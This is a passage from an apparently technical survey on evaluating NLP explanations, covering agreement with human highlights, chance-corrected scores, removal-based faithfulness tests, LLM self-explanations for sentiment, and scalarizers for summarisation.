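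The film reviews in ERASER show how much this matters. In the validation data, the original annotators marked about eight passages per review, with an average of 7 words each. Annotators who had to mark everything found about 12 passages, with an average of 13 words. In a review of average length, this comes to roughly 58 words under the original instructions and 148 under the exhaustive ones. Suppose that the 58 words are among the 148, and compare three explanations:

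| Explanation | Recall, original highlights | F1, original highlights | Recall, exhaustive highlights | F1, exhaustive highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 148 words | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the 58 words marked originally | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 58 of the other 90 words | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

The second explanation has perfect recall against the original highlights, although it misses most of the evidence. The third contains as much valid evidence as the second but has zero recall. The complete explanation scores lower than the second because its precision is low.

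If one piece of evidence is enough, another solution is to list the alternatives separately. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) describe a FEVER claim that the actress Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence in the source text gives the number, and the next describes how the first three marriages and the last one ended. Either sentence alone supports the claim, so Glockner et al. score an explanation only against the human rationale it most resembles. This rewards an explanation for including one good reason, but it can't show whether the explanation includes them all.

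### How far people agree

DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The table also gives the token F1 of people's highlights against the reference, and the highest token F1 among ERASER's rationale-selecting models.

| Dataset | κ | Token F1, people | Token F1, best model | Documents checked for agreement |
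|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 199 |
| CoS-E | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 100 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 96 |
| MultiRC | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 99 |
| e-SNLI | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 9,807 |
| FEVER | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 24 |

Human agreement sets a practical ceiling on overlap scores. On BoolQ, an explanation with a token F1 of 0.62 is already as close to the reference as a typical person's highlights, while the same score on FEVER leaves plenty of room for improvement. A method can score higher than a typical person by learning to imitate the majority, but that wouldn't show that people find its explanations more convincing.

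Some of these ceilings are probably too high. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own highlights. Movie Reviews had only two annotators, so a word presumably had a majority only if both marked it. This would explain why the annotators' recall was 0.989. Their precision of 0.693 would then mean that scoring one annotator against the other gives an F1 of about 0.69, not 0.80. The FEVER figure is based on only 24 documents, and Evidence Inference has no figure because one medical expert annotated each article.

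Agreement is lower on more subjective tasks. HateXplain is a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts that annotators classified as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen et al., 2026) reports that agreement on its highlights is 0.49 on Krippendorff's α, a measure similar to κ that allows for more than two annotators, while agreement on its labels is only 0.42. For a Portuguese dataset of comments about politicians, which two experts annotated, agreement is 0.62 on highlights and 0.75 on labels.

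### Words, spans and sentences

The unit of highlighting can affect a score as much as the quality of the explanation does. Suppose people highlight a four-word phrase in a 16-word sentence, and an explanation selects the whole sentence. Token precision is 0.25 and recall is 1, so token F1 is 0.40. The IOU is 0.25, too low to count as a match. If researchers first extend the human highlight to the whole sentence, every score is 1.

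Scoring sentences by their tokens also gives long sentences more weight. If the human rationale consists of one sentence of 30 words and another of 10, an explanation that selects only the long one has an IOU of 0.75. An explanation that selects only the short one has an IOU of 0.25, even though both explanations include one of the two necessary sentences. Glockner and colleagues avoid this by counting sentences instead of tokens, which gives both explanations an F1 of 0.67.

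They rescored a model from ERASER that selects a single sentence and bases its answer on it. The results for the same model are very different on Movie Reviews:

| Dataset | Token F1 | IOU F1 | Sentence F1, closest human rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.145 | 0.075 | 0.717 |
| FEVER | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.880 |
| MultiRC | 0.412 | 0.416 | 0.416 |

A film review has an average of 8.7 highlighted passages, most of them shorter than a sentence. A single selected sentence can't cover them all, and it includes words that nobody highlighted. Sentence F1 doesn't penalize either problem, because it compares the selection with only the closest rationale and counts whole sentences rather than words. FEVER usually has one highlighted sentence per claim, so the choice of measure matters less there. MultiRC always requires several sentences, and selecting only one of them gets a mediocre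 score on every measure.

Token F1 and IOU F1 can also rank models differently. DeYoung and colleagues trained a model to select individual words from film reviews, once with human highlights and once without. Training without highlights gave a better token F1 (0.322 against 0.285) but a far worse IOU F1 (0.012 against 0.124). Token F1 can credit scattered words individually, but such words seldom cover more than half of a highlighted phrase. Most attribution methods return scattered words, so IOU F1 suits them poorly unless the researcher first joins neighbouring words into spans.

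### Correcting for chance

A random ranking will also put some highlighted words near the top, especially if people highlighted much of the text. A simple correction rescales the score so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

On CoS-E, attention has an AUPRC of 0.606 and random order has 0.594, so the corrected score is 0.012 / 0.406 = 0.03. On Movie Reviews, attention has 0.417 and random order has 0.259, so the corrected score is 0.158 / 0.741 = 0.21. Attention's raw score is higher on CoS-E, but its corrected score is much lower there. The table applies the same correction to all of ERASER's AUPRC results.

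| Dataset | Random, raw | Attention, raw | Attention, corrected | Gradient, corrected | LIME, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.525 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.259 | 0.417 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| FEVER | 0.244 | 0.235 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| MultiRC | 0.186 | 0.244 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| CoS-E | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
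| e-SNLI | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

All three methods get their highest raw scores on CoS-E, but two of them do worse than chance on that dataset. Researchers need to measure the chance level by running random rankings through the same code. The share of highlighted text is a poor substitute, since people highlighted only about 27% of the words in CoS-E.

Token F1 needs a random baseline too. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) compared twelve existing attribution methods on CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Marking words at random scored 0.387, and all twelve methods scored lower, between 0.323 and 0.356. Each method had to mark its 15 top-ranked tokens. The similar scores suggest that these tokens often made up most of the sentence, so the ranking hardly mattered. Mihaila's own method scored 0.468, which the paper reports as 31% better than the best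 existing method. It is 21% better than random marking, and its score corrected for chance is 0.13.

### What agreement with people is worth

The main objection to treating human highlights as a standard is that an unfaithful explanation can score better than a faithful one. Suppose a classifier calls any comment hateful if it names a certain minority. For an insulting comment about that group, a faithful explanation would highlight the group's name, while people would highlight the insult. An attribution that wrongly points to the insult would get the better overlap score and hide the model's bias.

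Convincing explanations can also make wrong answers more credible. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found a language model's explanations persuasive even though its prediction was wrong. Human highlights have a similar weakness, because they record how people justify a label, which may not be how they arrived at it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points to psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated.

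Mihaila, by contrast, calls overlap the more principled standard for high-stakes uses, where people have to understand the explanation. Mihaila's reasons include three faults of removal tests: they create unnatural text, models can compensate for missing words, and nobody knows the true explanation. Mihaila therefore trained a small network, ExpNet, to predict human highlights from the attention weights in BERT's last layer. In each test, ExpNet learned from two tasks and explained a third. It had the highest token F1 on sentiment analysis, grammar and hate speech.

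Those results are evidence that ExpNet can produce highlights that look right to people, but not that BERT used the highlighted words. ExpNet learns only from BERT's correct predictions, with human highlights as the target, so it could learn to point to sensible words even where BERT relies on a shortcut.

ERASER's results show that overlap and faithfulness can rank methods in opposite orders or in the same one:

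| Method | Movie Reviews, AUPRC | Movie Reviews, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, AUPRC | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.513 | 0.437 |

Overlap with human highlights is not a reliable substitute for a removal test such as comprehensiveness. On Movie Reviews, attention agrees best with people, but LIME has the highest comprehensiveness. The e-SNLI results alone don't show this difference, because LIME scores best on both measures there. The difference is clearest on Evidence Inference, where attention has a corrected AUPRC of 0.50 but a comprehensiveness of −0.002, although the model performed poorly on that task.

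Overlap is more informative when researchers already know what the model used. Glockner and colleagues built a model that reads each sentence separately and bases its answer on the one it selects, so the selection is faithful by design, at least at the sentence level. Comparing the selected sentence with human highlights shows whether the model gives the right answer for the right reason. On MultiRC, a version that could select two sentences answered 67.7% of questions correctly, but it also selected all the necessary sentences in only 7.1% of cases, even after training on human highlights.

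Training models on highlights is the other practical reason to collect them. On FEVER, it raised the one-sentence model's agreement with people from 0.80 to 0.92, while accuracy hardly changed (90.1% to 90.7%). On a test set designed to defeat shortcuts in the wording of the claims, F1 rose from 65.1 to 67.8, but the trained version's results varied by several points between runs. Highlights also have to contain enough information to learn from, which is why *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) and *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) examine their sufficiency.

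### A cross-lingual study of the trade-off

A company may receive messages in Hindi but want explanations in English for its staff. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining in a different language from the input affects the evidence that a model cites. They used the English datasets e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain, along with machine translations into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B had to label each input, copy one to three pieces of evidence from it and write a short explanation.

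For the four other languages, the explanation was either in the language of the input or in English. The evidence was always in the input language, so the researchers could compare the two conditions directly. They measured plausibility by token F1. They defined comprehensiveness as the share of examples where masking the evidence changes the label, and sufficiency as the share where the evidence alone preserves it. Higher is better for both, unlike in ERASER.

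Asking for English lowered comprehensiveness in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, and 19 of these drops were statistically significant. Agreement with people rose in 16 of the 24. Four examples show the range:

| Task, language and model | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Hindi, Qwen | 0.719 → 0.461 | 0.253 → 0.387 | 0.417 → 0.467 |
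| e-SNLI, Bengali, Llama | 0.445 → 0.401 | 0.412 → 0.468 | 0.267 → 0.472 |
| FEVER, Hindi, Qwen | 0.579 → 0.101 | 0.334 → 0.612 | 0.197 → 0.243 |
| HateXplain, Chinese, Llama | 0.884 → 0.676 | 0.112 → 0.256 | 0.333 → 0.256 |

*The arrows run from explanations in the input language to explanations in English.*

Accuracy never changed by more than 0.01, so the models seem to have understood the input equally well in both conditions. The trade-off was clearest on e-SNLI and FEVER, where agreement rose in six of eight combinations on each dataset, compared with four of eight on HateXplain. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that slang and culturally specific insults are lost when the model has to explain its answer in English. In one Chinese example, the model stopped citing the slur that had determined its answer and cited more general hostility instead.

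The drop in comprehensiveness doesn't clearly show that faithfulness fell, because sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations. Banerjee and colleagues take the two changes as a sign that the model picks evidence that reads like a good summary but isn't what it relied on. Redundant evidence would produce the same pattern. The amount of masked text may also differ, since in one of their examples the model cites two pieces of evidence when it explains in Hindi and only one in English.

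The human reference is also rough. For e-SNLI, the researchers searched the input for words from people's written explanations instead of using the original highlights. They found matches for 72% of the explanation's words in English but only 47% in Arabic, where word forms change more. As a check, bilingual annotators rated how convincing the models' explanations were, and the ratings correlated with token F1 at 0.67. However, these annotators saw the written explanation but not the cited evidence, so the check supports overlap only as a rough indicator of how convincing the whole answer is.

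### Where no highlights exist

For a new task, researchers can collect highlights from several people per example. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend asking the same people for the label and the highlights, since someone who disagrees with a label can only guess at its justification. They also advise against relying on a few prolific workers. In one version of CoS-E, the same irrelevant sentence about rivers is the explanation for 529 questions, probably because of a single annotator.

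The researcher then has to combine the highlights. A majority vote keeps the words that most annotators chose, a union keeps every word that anyone chose, and a graded reference gives each word the share of annotators who chose it. Muscato and colleagues give an example from HateXplain in which three annotators highlighted six, eight and five words. The majority vote keeps six words and the union keeps nine. One of their models selected exactly the six, and another selected exactly the nine. Against the majority vote, the first model has an F1 of 1 and the second has 0.80. Against the union, the scores are reversed.

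The annotator who highlighted the most words in that example also chose a different label, "offensive" instead of "hate speech", so the union mixes reasons for two labels. It is safer to combine only the highlights of annotators who chose the label being explained, or to report a separate score for each label. A graded reference preserves more of the disagreement, but standard AUPRC still needs each word in the reference to be marked as either highlighted or not.

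Muscato and colleagues conclude that models trained on graded or union highlights generally do better, but their results are mixed. For one type of model on the Portuguese data, training on majority highlights gave the best IOU F1 (0.716), token F1 (0.745) and AUPRC (0.831).

Researchers can also measure whether explanations are useful, which requires no reference highlights. *Simulatability* is how much better people predict a model's answer when they see the explanation as well as the input. Wiegreffe and colleagues used a second model in place of people and had it predict the correct answer instead of the first model's. Human-written explanations raised its accuracy by 8 points on e-SNLI and by about 20 on CoS-E. Explanations from a model that generated them together with its answers lowered accuracy by about 1 point on e-SNLI and about 6 on CoS-E.

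An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to the model's reasoning.

Language models can now produce highlights too. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had them mark translation errors, errors in text generated from data, and propaganda techniques. The models agreed only moderately with skilled human annotators, but they made mistakes about as often as skilled crowdworkers and cost far less. These results may not fully carry over to explanations, because marking an error differs somewhat from marking the reason for a label.

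Mihaila used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to highlight the reasons for labels in about 6,000 sentences from film reviews and 2,400 ungrammatical sentences. The prompts came from trials on HateXplain and 30 human-annotated examples per task. On validation data, Claude's highlights had an F1 of 0.69 against human highlights for sentiment. For grammar, the paper gives 0.88 in one place and 0.81 in another, while GPT-3.5 scored only 0.37. Mihaila chose the best of seven prompts on the same validation data, so these figures are probably somewhat inflated.

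Mihaila used these highlights only for training and had people annotate the test data. This is sensible because a test set made by a language model would measure agreement with that model, which may share the habits of the one being explained. However, the paper's appendix describes two people checking highlights that Claude had already made, which weakens the human test data. Their high agreement on sentiment (α = 0.84) may partly reflect this common starting point. Editing a model's highlights saves time, but annotators should start with unmarked text for at least some of the test examples.

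## Sentiment analysis

A sentiment model classifies the opinion in a text as positive or negative, and sometimes as neutral. The label is fixed, the text usually stands alone, and neither main label normally depends on something missing from the text. The evidence tends to repeat, as the fidelity curves showed for both film-review datasets. Text length varies far more, from an average of 19 words per snippet in SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) to 774 per full text in Movie Reviews.

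Because the evidence in a film review repeats, removing one phrase should change the output little, and a few words should be enough to preserve it. Length also dilutes any score that averages over the removal of every word. If the words people highlighted carry all the evidence and an attribution ranks them first, sufficiency can be no worse than 0.11 in an average film review, where 82 of 774 words are highlighted. The limit is 0.34 in an SST snippet, where the highlights cover about a third of the words.

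Fixed percentages have the opposite problem on short texts, because the smallest ones select no words. In a 19-word snippet, three of the six terms in ERASER's comprehensiveness score are zero if the software rounds down, so even a perfect explanation can hardly score above half the null difference.

### A mixed review with a negation

A model labels this review negative with confidence 0.90: "The acting is great, but I found very little positive in the rest, and the ending is dull." The review and all the confidences, here and in the table, are invented.

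| Text removed | Confidence in "negative" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| "very" | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| "little" | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| "positive" | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| "dull" | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "great" | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| "very little positive" | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| "very little positive" and "dull" | 0.30 | 0.60 |

When words are deleted one at a time, "little" matters more than three times as much as "dull", and "positive" hardly matters. But deleting "little" leaves "I found very positive in the rest", which removes a complaint and adds praise. Deleting the whole phrase lowers confidence by only 0.12, so roughly 0.23 of the 0.35 drop from deleting "little" comes from praise that was never in the review.

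Removing whole phrases gives a more sensible result, with the two complaints mattering about equally. It also shows that the complaints are redundant, since removing both lowers confidence by 0.60, far more than the two separate falls combined. Adding up the word scores would not fix the problem, because the phrase's three words sum to 0.38. The attribution method itself has to treat the phrase as one unit.

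Sufficiency has a similar weakness, because a word can support the wrong label without its context. In a dataset of film-review sentences, one negative sentence says that a similar teen drama "was a better film". The annotators highlighted only "better", which reads as praise by itself.

### Where sentiment highlights come from

In the Movie Reviews dataset, annotators marked spans that justified the label but did not have to find every one, so an explanation can lose precision by selecting valid evidence they left unmarked. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) describes 1,800 annotated reviews, half of them positive. The reviews average 32 sentences, about eight of which contain a marked span.

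The unit also changes the chance score. People marked about 11% of the words, but about 25% of the sentences contained at least one marked word. Choosing eight sentences at random gives an expected F1 of about 0.25, while choosing 11% of the words at random gives about 0.11.

SST contains sentiment ratings for every phrase in each snippet's parse tree, but no highlights from annotators. Carton and colleagues converted these ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2, into highlights. Their algorithm starts with the whole snippet and works down through smaller phrases, highlighting a phrase if its sentiment is stronger, in either direction, than that of any smaller phrase inside it. In one snippet, it selected "surprisingly sincere" as a unit but only "awesome" from "awesome action photography".

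The rule can fail on negation. Suppose that "very little positive" has a rating of −1.2 and "positive" alone has +1.0. The phrase is stronger, so the algorithm highlights all three words. If "positive" had +1.5 instead, the phrase would be weaker than the word, and the algorithm could highlight "positive" as evidence in a negative review. Because the algorithm ignores the sign of a rating, it can also highlight "great" in the mixed review above, although that word supports the other label. An attribution that correctly gives "great" a negative score would then have lower recall.

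These highlights cover about 35% of the words, so marking every word in a snippet would give a token F1 of about 0.51, compared with 0.20 on Movie Reviews.

Highlights that people mark directly on similar text are much sparser. In *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations* (El Zini, Mansour and colleagues, 2022), ten data scientists marked individual words in 1,973 sentences from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, with more than one person working on each sentence. The union of their choices averaged 3.1 words out of 20.9, and the intersection averaged only 0.9. In 934 sentences, no word was common to all the annotators, so the intersection contained nothing for an explanation to match. The annotators highlighted nothing in 82 sentences, such as "not even the hanson brothers can save it", because understanding the opinion required outside knowledge.

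An overlap score on "SST" or "Rotten Tomatoes" thus means little unless the paper specifies whose highlights it used and how it combined them.

### LIME, SHAP and anchors on short reviews

El Zini and colleagues trained eight sentiment models on IMDb reviews and explained their predictions on the annotated sentences. Besides LIME and SHAP, they used *anchors*, a method that searches for a set of words whose presence makes the model almost always give the same label, whatever the other words are. To test faithfulness, they gave each model only the words in the explanation and measured its accuracy. The table shows results for three of the models, with the lowest importance threshold for LIME and SHAP.

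| Model | Full text | LIME words | SHAP words | Anchors words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.9% | 92.6% | 87.6% | 67.3% |
| RoBERTa | 90.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 82.3% |
| simple convolutional network | 71.4% | 88.4% | 69.1% | 55.4% |

For seven of the eight models, accuracy was higher with LIME's words than with the full text. El Zini and colleagues suggest that LIME finds the words where the sentiment is concentrated. That fits the expectation that a few words suffice, but they describe the full-text accuracies as results on IMDb, so the apparent gain comes from comparing accuracies on two different datasets. Comparing the explanation methods with each other is more informative, but the researchers did not equalise the number of words, which may have put anchors at a disadvantage. They also measured accuracy against the correct label, so an explanation of a wrong prediction gets credit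 if its words lead the model to the right answer.

Anchors agreed best with people, but six of the eight models were least accurate when given only the words it selected. Similarly, Dhaini and colleagues found that on full film reviews, DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, had the best overall faithfulness scores, but SHAP had the best overlap with human highlights.

### Asking a model to name its own important words

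A large language model can label a review and then list the words that determined the label. Researchers can test this *self-explanation* as they would any other rationale, by removing the listed words from the review.

*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of ChatGPT's explanations of its own sentiment labels, using 100 SST sentences. For each sentence, ChatGPT gave a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an importance score for every word. When the label came first, the model's own scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.27 and a sufficiency of 0.22, almost the same as LIME's 0.27 and 0.20. The self-explanations took much less computation, since LIME needed an average of 183 altered sentences for each explanation. Without a random baseline, however, we can't tell from these figures whether either method found the words that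 most influenced the label.

The confidence numbers were also too coarse for the test. Deleting one word left the stated confidence unchanged for 54.5% of words, and for 82.6% when the explanation came before the label. A sentence praising "one of the greatest" adventure films still got a confidence of 0.80 after the researchers cut it to "One of the , movies". Huang and colleagues think the model may treat the gaps as typing errors. Researchers who have access to the probabilities of the label tokens should use these instead of a number the model writes.

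Asking a model for an explanation can change the behaviour being studied. ChatGPT's accuracy was 92% when it gave only a label, 88% when it explained the label afterwards and 85% when it explained first. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites similar effects to argue that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. At a minimum, researchers should use the same prompt for the original text and the altered one.

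In an earlier version of *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) tested four open-weight models. On English SST sentences, the words the models named mostly agreed moderately with human highlights (κ of 0.4–0.6). On news articles about forced labour, which average 945 tokens, κ ranged from 0.12 to 0.48.

Brandl and Eberle then masked the words the models had named and measured how the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers changed. Masking these words had at least as much effect as masking the words people highlighted, and more than masking the top words from gradient-based attributions. The comparison with people is fair because Brandl and Eberle ordered both sets of words by testing which ones lowered the gap most. They left the attributions in their own order, which makes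 that comparison unfair. When they masked the named words in random order, the gap fell less at first. The attributions also gave high scores to formatting tokens, such as the one that marks the start of the text, so it makes sense for a sentiment test to rank only the tokens of the review.

#### How much can one word change?

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) had two versions of the model Tulu-2 name the most important word in each input, then replaced that word with "[REDACTED]" and counted how often the label changed. On Sentiment140, a dataset of tweets, the label changed for 12.0% of explanations from the smaller model and 14.0% from the larger one. On the inference dataset SNLI, the rates were 19.9% and 17.7%.

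These rates are low mostly because removing any single word leaves the label of most tweets unchanged. To build training data, Doi and colleagues also tried every word and chose the one whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Removing it changed the label in 34.2% of 1,000 tweets for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger one. With two labels, no other single word could do better, so these figures are effectively the maximum. On the same tweets, the models' own choices reached 12.4% and 13.4%, or 36% and 44% of that maximum.

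Training on the most influential words raised the rates on Sentiment140 to 30.0% and 25.5%. The models' explanations also improved when the prompt allowed several words, from 21.6% to 45.1% for the smaller model, but that comparison does not hold the number of removed words constant.

#### Editing a review to reverse its label

The newest study replaces evidence instead of deleting it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten Llama and Qwen models label film reviews and then make minimal edits that would reverse the label. Each model then classified its own edited text. In one condition, the model first listed the words that had caused the label and was told to change only those. Some of the results on Movie Reviews are:

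| Model | Label reversed, plain request | Label reversed, words named first | Edits inside human highlights, plain request | Edits inside human highlights, words named first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 3.0% | 3.5% | 33% | 30% |
| Llama, 8B | 79.9% | 93.5% | 36% | 46% |
| Llama, 70B | 82.4% | 89.4% | 44% | 58% |
| Qwen, 7B | 64.8% | 80.9% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen, 72B | 94.0% | 82.9% | 54% | 60% |

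Model size had the largest effect. Having models name the words before editing brought the edits closer to human highlights for nine of the ten models, but had a mixed effect on how often labels were reversed. Kalyvas and colleagues describe it as lowering faithfulness. On film reviews, it did so for four Qwen models compared with the plain request, but the other two Qwen models and all four Llama models reversed more labels.

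When the 70B Llama model named the words first, it needed to change only about 8% of a review, measured by edit distance. Kalyvas and colleagues note that swapping a few sentiment words is often enough to reverse the label of a film review, whereas e-SNLI requires changes to entities, actions or relations. But a reversed label is weaker evidence about the original words than a removal test, because the new words alone might have reversed it.

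### What pruning does to sentiment scores

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* provides removal scores for five recent models on three sentiment datasets: TweetEval, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2 (the two-label version of SST). Before pruning, LIME explanations had these scores on SST-2:

| Model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.108 | 0.052 |
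| Llama-3 8B | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.097 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.689 | 0.110 | 0.126 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.899 | 0.391 | 0.350 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.919 | 0.354 | 0.367 |

The Qwen models have the best comprehensiveness and the worst sufficiency. They probably start with higher confidence, so their confidence can drop more in both tests. This is a reason to compare models with normalised AOPC or at least the null difference. Llama-2 is no better than guessing on this dataset, so its scores are of little use for judging explanations of sentiment.

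Removing attention layers made faithfulness scores erratic. With four layers removed, Mistral's accuracy on SST-2 rose to 0.769 but comprehensiveness fell to 0.042. With twelve removed, accuracy fell to 0.573 and comprehensiveness rose to 0.269. Across the three sentiment datasets, the paper found that faithfulness fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not in 24 of 30 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. For multiple-choice questions, it found this in none of 30. The paper suggests that short labels are partly responsible, since confidence depends on only one or two tokens, so noise does not average out.

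Overlap with human highlights stayed fairly stable during pruning, but the evidence is limited. Four annotators marked 23 different texts per dataset, and their agreement on the sentiment texts was low (α of 0.33–0.39). The importance scores also covered the prompt, so the removal tests may have deleted part of the instructions as well as the text being classified.

### A recommended setting for sentiment

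| Choice | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unit in short texts | phrases that keep negations and words such as "very" with what they modify | deleting "little" alone can turn criticism into praise |
| Unit in full reviews | sentences, then phrases within the most important sentences | 32 sentences are far cheaper to test than 774 words |
| Removal operator | deletion of whole units, repeated with neutral replacement text | the two have different faults |
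| Output | probability of the original label, from the label tokens | written confidence is too coarse |
| Baselines | an empty review with the prompt intact, and several random selections of equal length | models differ in their default label, and longer selections have an advantage |
| Amount removed, short texts | the top one, two and three phrases | small percentages select nothing |
| Amount removed, full reviews | the top 2, 4, 8 and 16 sentences | people marked about eight, and other sentences may repeat the opinion |

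To keep the replacement text neutral, researchers can have a separate sentiment classifier discard replacements that express an opinion.

Sufficiency, measured by keeping the same numbers of units that comprehensiveness removes, shows whether an explanation includes enough evidence for the label. It has also distinguished attributions from chance better than comprehensiveness on IMDb and SST2 when the amount of text is equal. Claiming that an explanation includes *all* the evidence requires comprehensiveness, which should include a test that removes all the selected phrases together.

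### Topic classification and abuse detection

Topic classification, such as sorting news into sport, business or technology, also tends to have repeated evidence, but often the same names and nouns recur, so the researcher should remove every occurrence of a word at once. Single words are a more reasonable unit here, since "not a football match" is still about football. Doi and colleagues found that redacting one self-named word changed the topic of 24.8% and 18.5% of AG-News articles, compared with 12.0% and 14.0% of labels on Sentiment140. Some evidence may still work only in combination, as Edin and colleagues suspect for AG-News. When there are more than two labels, recording which topic replaces the original also helps, since a change from business to technology may mean less than a change from business to sport.

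Abuse detection needs a larger change because a comment is labeled harmless when it lacks abuse. For comments that the model labels abusive, researchers can use the sentiment setting and remove all the insults together. For comments it labels harmless, they should exclude the usual removal scores from the average and separately report the model's output for an empty comment. They should also remove the names of social groups separately from the insults to find out whether the model relies on a name alone.

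## Summarisation

Unlike a sentiment label, a summary has no single probability, and it can make several claims that come from different parts of the source article. The word "faithful" is also confusing here because summarisation researchers already use it in a different sense.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

In work on summarisation, "faithful" usually describes the summary. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) defines faithfulness as how accurately a generated text reflects the information in its input. In its example, a patient's record lists pneumonia and antibiotics, and a text says that the patient received amoxicillin. The text is unfaithful because the record doesn't name the antibiotic, even though amoxicillin is a common treatment for pneumonia. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses the word in the same way, and prompts a language model to accept a summary sentence only if the source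 directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it.

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the model relied on, whether or not the summary is correct. Suppose an article reports that a firm's profits rose from £2 million to £3 million, and the summary says they rose by £3 million. The summary is unfaithful to the article, but an explanation that points to the article's sentence about profits is faithful to the model if the model relied on that sentence.

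*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *corroborative* attribution, which finds the parts of the input that support a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which finds the parts that caused the model to make it. If a summary misreports profits because the model misread a sentence, a corroborative method might find nothing, while a contributive method should find the misread sentence.

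A factual-consistency score can't show whether an explanation is faithful to the model, even in what looks like a removal test. *Where did you get that?* (2025) removes sentences from a document one at a time and recomputes SummaC, a score for whether a document supports a summary. The summary stays the same and the model that generated it never runs again, so the results would be identical if a different model had generated the same summary in a different way.

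The two kinds of attribution can still be useful together. On two question-answering datasets, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the sentences that had most influenced a model's answer, then gave the model only those sentences and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model was better at identifying its own incorrect answers this way than when given the whole text.

### Turning a summary into a number

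A removal test needs a number that can go up or down. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call a function that supplies one a *scalarizer*. If the model's token probabilities are available, they use the mean log probability of the original summary:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(y<sub>t</sub> | y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>, x), for t = 1 to ℓ

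Here x is the article, complete or with parts removed, and y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>ℓ</sub> are the tokens of the summary that the model generated from the complete article. The formula uses the probability the model assigns to each of these tokens, given x and the tokens before it, so the model doesn't generate a new summary when parts of the article are removed. With a single output token, this is the log probability of a label, so the formula extends the usual test for classifiers.

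Take an invented article with three sentences:

1. A fire destroyed the town's library on Monday night.
2. The building opened in 1911.
3. Nobody was hurt.

The model's summary is "Fire destroys town library", and each word is one token.

| Article | "Fire" | "destroys" | "town" | "library" | Mean log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.31 |
| without sentence 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | −1.41 |
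| without sentence 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 | −0.33 |

Removing the first sentence lowers the score by 1.10, so the words of the summary are on average about a third as likely as before. Removing the second lowers it by only 0.02. The probability of "library" doesn't change in either case, because "Fire destroys town" already makes it a likely next word. A token can therefore depend more on the rest of the summary than on the article.

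Removing the first sentence lowers the total log probability by 4.38, which makes the whole summary about 80 times less likely. Unlike the mean, the total grows with the length of the summary, so totals are only comparable for the same output.

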